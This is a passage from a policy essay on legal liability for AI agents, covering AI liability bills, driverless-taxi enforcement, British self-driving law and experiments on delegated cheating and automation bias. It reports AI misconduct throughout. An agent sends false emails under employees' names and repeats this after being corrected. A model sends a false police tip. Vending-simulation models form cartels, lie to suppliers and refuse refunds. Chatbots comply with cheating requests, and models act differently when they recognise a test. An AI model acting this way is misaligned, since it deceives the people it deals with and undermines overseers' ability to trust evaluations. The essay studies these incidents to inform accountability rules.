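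Under the exception for foreseeability, a defendant may also be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what Mona did. The same evidence can support this argument and the argument that Mona acted by itself, which is no longer acceptable. The unpredictability argument gets weaker each time an AI agent does something similar. An owner that keeps no records of such incidents might hope to use it for longer, but a claimant could reply that a reasonable owner would have kept them.

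### A federal bill on hacking

The AI Agent Accountability Act would change the CFAA. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. At a Senate hearing the day before, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had testified that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, especially for hacking that no human intended.

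The bill would make both operators and developers liable for damage and loss from hacking, with criminal penalties as well as civil claims. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a separate test for each. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of hacking. An operator, usually the owner, would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause such damage. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

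Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that it never tested for hacking skills, because it should have known about them. An owner that never looked at what its AI agent was doing could still truthfully say that it did not know. The bill would therefore remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant but leave owners with a reason not to monitor their agents. Adding "or should have known" to the operator's test would largely solve this, though it would also expose to liability people like the florist, who could not recognise the warning signs.

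In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so a prosecutor could have used the easier test. The bill would not have covered Mona's emails, which involved no hacking.

### Making developers pay without fault

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, prefers strict liability. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to her press release. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, the developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

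A claimant such as Hugging Face would no longer need to show that anybody intended the break-in or was careless about it. This is the most direct answer to Weil's argument, at least for damages. It would also give developers a strong reason to build checks into their AI agents, but would do much less to encourage owners to use them. If the developer pays whether or not the owner was watching, the owner gains from watching only if the owner might also be sued or the developer can recover some of the money from the owner.

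The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a much narrower proposal for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) would treat developing the most powerful AI models as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting or storing explosives, but only once a model had caused a catastrophe. The developer would then be strictly liable and could not argue that the model had acted on its own or appeared to have intentions. The proposal has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

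Its threshold is very high. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over 12 months. The developer must also have trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. None of the four test violations comes close to this threshold, and the Hugging Face break-in probably does not either.

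The bill expressly exempts owners from its strict liability, so oversight cannot affect what they owe under it. They would remain liable under negligence and other existing rules. The bill would also cancel contracts that make other companies reimburse the developer of such a model. The institute argues that developers use these contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that cannot test or repair the model. That argument is fair when a florist would have to reimburse OpenAI for harm caused by a bioweapon. It is less convincing for ordinary accidents, where a florist might promise to check the greenhouse each morning, because the florist can do that better than the developer.

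The Future of Life Institute has also written a model bill on product liability. In its summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that the biggest AI companies benefit from the courts' uncertainty about whether AI models are products. A victim who relies on product liability has to prove a defect, which the bill on catastrophes would not require.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, deals mainly with AI agents that shop for consumers. It would require companies that provide these agents to protect users' data, act with ordinary prudence and keep records that others can check. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an AI agent exceeds its authority.

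### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration has said it would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

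Bessent's statement describes what the law might become better than what it is now. For wrongs that require intent, creators may not be liable for what they build, and courts can only partly change this without Congress. Trahan's draft would create a new rule that brings the law much closer to Bessent's principle. The administration's approach also leaves open whether the developer or the owner should pay. Eastland (2026) predicts conflicts over this in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

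The White House has made direct demands of AI companies as well as relying on lawsuits. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had sent the police a false tip during testing. As with Mona's emails, an AI agent gave officials false information and no human appears to have intended it. Offences of false reporting usually require the person to know that the report is false, so the company may avoid liability here too if no human had that knowledge.

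A better right to sue would not help the police or the licensing department much, since each lost a little time and neither is likely to go to court over it. Hugging Face could use a law like Trahan's, because it is a company with lawyers and a measurable loss.

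## Traffic offences by driverless taxis

A court can usually convict a driver of a traffic offence without proof of intent. In September 2025, however, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a taxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody at the wheel, so they had no driver to charge. The car belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis driven by software. The officers did not write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to their social media post, quoted by Carrier Management (2025). They reported a "glitch" to the company instead.

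Californian law let officers cite only human drivers for moving violations, such as speeding or an illegal turn, as a San Bruno sergeant explained in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. This rule is sensible for ordinary cars because it punishes the driver rather than a friend who lent them the car. But in San Bruno, nobody got a ticket for the Waymo's illegal U-turn, although Waymo had developed the software, put the car on the road and collected the fares.

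Waymo pays parking tickets. It received 589 in San Francisco in 2024 and about 8,300 between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. Fines for the later period came to $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets*. That is about $115 a ticket, or roughly $10 to $15 a week for each of the company's cars in the Bay Area. One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). Waymo says it is working on its parking. But the fines look rather like the licence fee that Justice Frankfurter worried about in food law, since a company that wanted to avoid them could presumably have programmed its cars to avoid that stretch.

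### The notice of noncompliance

In 2024 California passed AB 1777, whose provisions on moving violations by driverless cars took effect on 1 July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene or sends it to the company.

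The manufacturer must then forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car had put people at risk and asked for a priority review. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The DMV can ask for video of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV has said it will investigate each notice and decide what the company has to fix, and that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem.

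The notice carries no fine. No set number of notices causes a company to lose its permit, whereas a human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence. Under the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened.

Another weakness is that the DMV depends on the company to pass on police notices about itself. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they could check that a notice had arrived, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Hiding a notice would usually be foolish, because the company would risk losing a permit worth far more than any ticket. Still, requiring the police to send the DMV a copy would cost almost nothing.

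It is unclear how many notices officers have issued. Maxwell's November 2026 article gives exact figures for parking tickets but none for notices. The best-known incident since July apparently did not lead to one. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic while they cleared debris, and a Waymo car tried to get past them until they blocked it with their cruisers. Nobody reported a citation, and the Highway Patrol said it had not contacted Waymo before or afterwards, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

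### Losing the freeways

Waymo was nevertheless punished within days. On 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from Californian freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company had been warned. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall for the same problem in June. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

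Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A $115 ticket would have been very unlikely to make the company do this, since it plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months.

The DMV could not have imposed a freeway ban before April 2026. Its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it had used them against just two companies. One was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. After a series of incidents in August 2023, including a collision with a fire engine, the DMV, which had no milder penalty available, persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost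 its driverless permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging, and it never got the permit back.

Under the new rules, the DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, or the hours, roads or weather in which they drive, or it can require a human in the car. The DMV can impose smaller penalties more easily, so companies have more reason to expect them.

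A permit also allows the regulator to treat repeated violations as one problem. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those violations came after the company had written to reassure the district, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Waymo's software drives far more than any person, so although a person with 19 such offences would probably not still be driving, the fair comparison is with human drivers over the same number of miles. California now requires companies to report both their notices and their mileage, so the DMV can calculate the number of notices per mile. But the five violations after the letter are harder to excuse, much like Mona's second false email.

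### The British scheme

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the same problem more fully. The government must authorise a vehicle before the Act treats it as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government must also set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

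Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which must make sure the vehicle continues to meet the test. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money to do the job. If a vehicle, such as a driverless taxi, makes journeys without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee those journeys and deal with any problems. The same company can fill both roles, as Waymo does in practice in California.

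Other vehicles will need somebody in the driving seat who can take over when the car signals, whom the Act calls the user in charge. While the car drives itself, the user in charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. They still have to be fit and licensed to drive, keep the car insured and roadworthy, and make sure children wear seat belts. They must also respond if the car signals them to take over. The car has to give them enough time, but they lose the immunity once that time has passed. Even if they have fallen asleep, the car must be able to deal with the situation safely.

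The Act treats something the car does as a traffic infraction if a human driver would have committed an offence by doing it. The regulator can then order the responsible company to correct the problem, compensate those affected or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, can be a crime. The California notice, by contrast, mainly starts an investigation.

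An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for accidents. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The policy can put some of the loss on an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

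Neither Act has had much practical effect so far. The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they applied only to vehicles on a government list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. That Act replaces the list with authorisation. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots under separate permits from spring 2026. On that timetable, no user in charge can claim the immunity before 2027. California, by contrast, has already taken a large company's cars off the freeway.

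### Letting the passenger look away

In both places, the law specifies before any accident which company is responsible for the software. The police do not have to establish whether the car is a legal agent, an employee or a tool, and nobody has to find a human who intended the U-turn.

Britain does not require the user in charge to watch the road, because people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails. A driver who has watched a car handle 10,000 junctions correctly is unlikely to be paying attention at the next one. Prosecuting that driver would do little for safety and would give the manufacturer someone else to blame. A car that needs constant watching does not meet the definition of self-driving and cannot be authorised as such, so its driver remains responsible in the ordinary way.

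When a taxi has no driver, the job of overseeing it moves to the company. This mattered in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the car is doing. Since July, local emergency officials have also been able to order driverless cars out of an area within two minutes.

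This is the opposite of the rule in food law, which requires the head of a supermarket chain to make sure that somebody is watching the warehouse. But both rules put the duty on whoever can correct the cause of the problem. Park could change how Acme cleaned its warehouses, whereas a taxi passenger has no power over Waymo's software.

### A licence for Mona

If Britain's scheme applied to business software, Andon Labs would need authorisation for Pion and would be responsible for Pion's violations. The florist would be something like a user in charge. She would have to insure the shop, install updates and respond to Pion's requests for help, but she would not have to read Pion's emails.

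That would work fairly well for the sandwich. A fridge alarm is a clear request for help, and it is reasonable to hold the florist responsible if she ignores it. The same approach would not have prevented the false email, because Mona did not treat using a colleague's name as a problem and so had no reason to ask for help. Driverless cars can also miss their own mistakes, as happened in the construction zones, but engineers can at least list the situations in which a car should ask for help. Writing such a list for everything a café manager does is much harder.

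An approval test would be harder still. California requires manufacturers to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before the cars can drive without one. Manufacturers must also prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Miles are a useful measure because one mile of city driving is somewhat like another, but a café's work has no similar unit. A year of correct bread orders would not show how Mona would write to a licensing department. A change of model, such as Mona's move from Gemini to GPT-5.5, might also make earlier test results worthless.

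Even the British definition of an infraction would have to be adapted for businesses run by AI agents. It is easy to decide whether a car's turn would have been illegal with a human driving, because the answer seldom depends on the driver's state of mind. For fraud or a false statement, the regulator would also have to decide what a hypothetical human manager would have known and intended.

The lack of a licence for AI agents that run businesses is a more practical problem. Waymo obeys the DMV because it cannot carry passengers in California without a permit, but nobody needs a permit to sell software that answers a café's email. The café has a food registration, and inspectors could close its kitchen, but that would hurt the owner without stopping the same AI agent from making the same mistake in 200 other cafés. If the AI agent itself needed a permit, a regulator could restrict it in all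 of them at once.

A general permit for business software would be excessive, since it would cover a florist who only wanted help with her invoices. Permits for a few dangerous tasks, such as deciding how long food is safe or hiring waste hauliers, seem more feasible. A regulator could then impose partial restrictions, as California does, and forbid Mona to hire hauliers until Andon Labs had added a licence check, while still letting it order bread. The florist should get immunity only for tasks that an AI agent has permission to do alone. Otherwise she could stop watching Pion before anyone had shown that this was safe.

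Compulsory insurance would be the easiest part to copy because it does not depend on an approval test. It would pay the customer's hospital bill even if the café were a separate company with no money. An insurer might demand a fridge alarm and temperature records before it offered cover, which would give the owner a reason to check the kitchen. A fair price would be harder to set than for cars, because insurers have records of millions of car accidents but very few cafés have an AI manager. Insurance modelled on the 2018 Act would not refund the party deposit, since it covers injuries and damaged property but not a broken promise.

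## Experiments on delegated rule-breaking and on human supervision

Liability rules depend on assumptions about how owners instruct AI agents, what the agents do with those instructions, and whether people watch software more closely when they may be held responsible for what it does. An insurer makes a similar assumption when it requires a fridge alarm and expects somebody at the café to respond to it. Researchers have tested the assumptions behind liability rules, but mostly in settings where cheating or carelessness has almost no consequences.

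### Cheating on a die roll

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

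Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report them. How they gave the instruction greatly affected how many were honest.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report after each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | What the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
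| A program trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports, honest or dishonest, to train it on | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These figures come from a study of 597 people. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for the half who delegated were almost the same.

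Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one has explicitly told the program to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can collect the money from false reports without specifying any of them. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, most of those who turned the dial would probably have been honest if they had reported the rolls themselves.

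The 15% figure should be read with care because the study counted any setting short of full accuracy as a request to cheat. The dial also set accuracy against profit, so participants could see the trade-off. An owner who tells an AI agent to run a café at a profit sees no such trade-off. The owner may therefore be more innocent than the participants were, but can benefit from cheating in the same way.

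### Instructions in plain language

Owners usually instruct AI agents in words, so a third study is closer to their situation. It asked 390 people to write instructions telling a human and an AI model how to report the rolls. According to the participants themselves, about a quarter of their instructions requested some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. Independent readers put the share at 40%, mainly because they found more requests for partial cheating. Some instructions only hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who asked the machine to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

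About half of the human delegates refused requests for full cheating, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with such requests 98% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

In a fourth study, which used a tax task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to report their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. The AI models obeyed roughly 60% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of the full cheating requests in the die-roll task. Human delegates obeyed about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

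A dishonest owner with human staff has to ask an employee to cheat, and the employee may refuse or later testify. An AI agent that obeys removes this obstacle. It may also leave more evidence, as Köbis and colleagues point out, but a log of the owner's instructions only helps a prosecutor if the owner wrote something incriminating, and "Make a profit" would not be enough.

An offence that requires a dishonest instruction, or knowledge of a particular lie, will therefore miss much of the profitable cheating. Wilful blindness does not fill this gap, because setting a broad goal is a normal way to delegate. Such an offence also gives owners a reason to keep their instructions short, whereas a rule that makes them pay for the harm regardless of their instructions does not. A court hearing a negligence claim could also consider whether a careful owner would have set a profit goal without any limits.

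The study suggests that those limits should be specific. Researchers added one of three warnings to the instructions, and the most effective was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity left most of the models cheating, although GPT-4 responded well to it. Adding a specific ban is easy, so a court could reasonably expect one after a first violation. Expecting one earlier is harder to justify, because the owner would have to anticipate the violation. A ban can also be too specific. After somebody told Mona to stop writing under one employee's name, it used another's.

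These AI models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The participants' own behaviour is less likely to have changed.

In a supplementary study, people chose a delegate after seeing how several had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest delegates and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An owner could unintentionally choose a dishonest AI model by picking whichever one makes the most money.

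### Vending machines told to make money

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation that lets owners compare AI models in this way. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Its instructions are to maximise profit and to expect no help from the company that owns the machine. They state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

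The main problem in the first version was incompetence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around when the model's context window filled up. That casts a little doubt on the company's later explanation that Mona repeated orders because of limited memory, although Mona runs on newer models.

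By 2026 the models were competent enough to profit from misconduct. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes how Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and it made less money than Opus 4.7. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

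Claude Opus 5 competed in July against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes one episode in which Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could report problems to a "management" address, which only ever replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it.

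Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, but later moved towards similar schemes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Opus 5 also worked out, correctly within the simulation, that it could save money by not answering customers who wanted refunds, since it saw no clear penalty for this.

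Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three newer models with earlier ones. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it deliberately invented the number.

| AI model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
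| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Some of the lies required effort to construct. For example, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts.

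The most profitable model, GPT-6 Astra, was also honest, so an AI agent does not have to cheat to do well. But Astra cost $810 in fees for a simulated year, whereas GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers, cost $104 and earned 93% as much. A florist who compared only profits and fees would choose Sol. She would not have asked it to lie, and she would probably not find out, because any losses would fall on her suppliers.

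The simulation does not show whether oversight would have helped, because management never intervened in the July games. In a useful next experiment, management would cancel some of the cartels or deduct unpaid refunds from the final balance, and researchers would measure how the models' behaviour changed.

### AI models that recognise the test

Five days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two companies used different tests, and a model may treat a simulated business as a game. Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that AI models can tell simulations from real business as reliably as people tell video games from life.

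Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous author peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, in a small experiment that peralice calls very tentative. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line about the task being part of a test of behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1. Anthropic's audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2, found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

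Fable 5.2 also recognised the vending simulation and recalled details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. A café owner who relied on such a test might learn very little about how the model treats real customers.

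Andon Labs has since tested models on real businesses. On 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five companies on Pion, with $1,000 for each company and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money over that period. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. According to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the businesses made twelve sales in total, far too few to learn how the models treat customers who want refunds. The rules also required easy refunds, unlike those of the vending simulation.

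### Accountability and automation bias

If AI agents sometimes cheat without being told to, an owner needs someone who will notice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for other information, makes cheating harder to notice. It leads people to miss problems the system does not report, or to follow its advice against better evidence.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task with help from an imperfect computer aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

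Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students showed a strong bias toward relying on an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that required a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while those without one missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92, although they knew that their gauges were always right.

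The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still failed to check. Telling a barista that Mona makes mistakes may therefore do little to keep the barista alert. The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The results for accountability were weaker among professional pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. This may be because pilots already feel responsible for their passengers. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

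A small study of 52 students suggests that accountability matters more when the software is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students used a decision aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, unless they were accountable for their performance.

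### Recent studies of people checking AI

Experiments with newer AI show that the form of the incentive matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested different rewards on 180 people who made decisions with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on the advice and improved the joint performance of the person and the AI, while static ones led people to chase the reward at the expense of the task. A café that paid its staff a fixed bonus for each of Mona's emails that they rejected might have the same problem.

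Being watched can also lead people to trust AI too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered questions about images and could switch to an AI recommendation. Concern about how they would look to others reduced the rate at which they took opportunities to switch by 6.9 percentage points from 79%, even though it had no effect on their pay. They also gave fewer correct answers. A manager who has to justify every approval may similarly overrule a sensible bread order to show that a human is still needed.

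Professional training does not remove automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an AI model showed significant bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

All of these people were receiving advice, whereas an owner who supervises an AI agent has to decide whether it may act. Two experiments reproduce that situation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent, using one of four screens. One screen showed little beyond the request, while the fullest linked the request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants an assistant that attempted 18 actions,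 seven of which went beyond its task, and tested whether permission rules written by the participants improved protection against such overreach.

These experiments vary the information or the permissions, but not the consequences for a reviewer who makes a mistake, so they cannot show whether the threat of liability improves supervision of AI agents. The first one, however, raises a problem that accountability alone cannot solve. A request to hire a haulier for the café's grease looks harmless unless the screen also shows that the haulier has no licence. Without that information, even a very conscientious reviewer would probably approve it.

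### From the company's liability to the person who checks

Legal liability often falls on a company, while someone who works for it does the checking. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. People who share a task with an automated system can feel less responsible for it. A barista who approves Mona's emails is responsible for checking them, but may never have to explain an approval. If the company lost a lawsuit over one of those emails, the barista might still check them the same way.

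The owner would have to pass the accountability on to the barista who reads the emails. The experiments suggest having the barista explain a sample of decisions, including correct approvals, and judging the barista on accuracy. Counting only how many emails the barista clears in an hour would encourage quick approval. American food law allows prosecution of the head of the company, which makes someone personally accountable, but that person seldom reads the emails.

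None of these experiments exposed anyone to real legal liability. Participants in the die-roll studies could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and students in a flight simulator could not crash a real plane. The threat of a large fine might make a reviewer much more careful, but a fine is unlikely on any given day and may come years later, whereas an experimenter can ask for an explanation the same day.

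Akey and Appel's study of polluting plants did involve real liability, and the plants that responded mainly changed their equipment and production processes rather than their record keeping. Owners of AI agents may respond in the same way. An owner worried about who hauls away the grease could ask a tired barista to read every contract more carefully, or could block payments to unlicensed hauliers, which would not depend on the barista's attention.

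## How the regimes compare and what each leads an owner to do

An owner will pay for a payment block or a careful reader only if it expects to lose more without one. What it can lose depends on which branch of law applies to the violation. In the table below, "no defence" means that an owner is liable even if it took care, although care still makes the violation less likely.

| Violation | Branch of law | Who answers | On what condition | Effect of oversight |
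|---|---|---|---|---|
| False email | Criminal law on false statements and misuse of identity | Probably nobody | A person at the company knew or intended it | Hurts if a reviewer notices the false name and sends the email anyway |
| False email | EU data protection | Owner | At least negligence | Helps |
| Sandwich | American food law | The company and its head | The head could have prevented the sale and did not | Helps, but an ignored warning hurts |
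| Sandwich | British food law | Owner | Unsafe food, and no proof of due diligence | Helps, as part of the defence |
| Sandwich | EU product liability | The café, and the developer if the AI agent was defective | A defect caused the injury | No defence |
| Sandwich | Vicarious liability, if courts extend it to AI agents | Owner | A human manager would have been careless | No defence, and can hurt an owner that buys the whole service from a contractor |
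| Grease, with hazardous waste | CERCLA | The owner that arranged the disposal | Strict | No defence, and giving orders can make a parent company liable |
| Grease | Clean Water Act, civil | The haulier and whoever controlled the work | Strict | Lowers the penalty, but controlling the haulier can create liability |
| Grease | Clean Water Act, criminal | Responsible officers | Negligence or knowledge | Helps, unless somebody spots the missing licence and does nothing |
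| False refund promise | Agency law | Owner | The promise was the owner's own, or Mona appeared to have authority | Helps if the owner corrects the promise in time |
| False refund promise | Negligent misrepresentation | Owner | A careless false statement that the customer relied on | Helps |

The customer who ate the sandwich can also sue for negligence, but product liability is easier to prove. The customer who lost a deposit has no claim under the EU directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. The table omits licensing because an AI agent that runs a café needs no licence.

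### Position, knowledge and control

Mona is not liable for any of these violations, and the victims would gain little if it were. Today's AI agents cannot own assets (Xu 2026, *The Agent Economy*), so victims could collect nothing on a judgment against one. Even if AI agents had their own cryptographic wallets, as Xu wants, an agent with €500 could pay victims only that amount, and its owner could use it to avoid liability, much as the owner might use an underfunded subsidiary.

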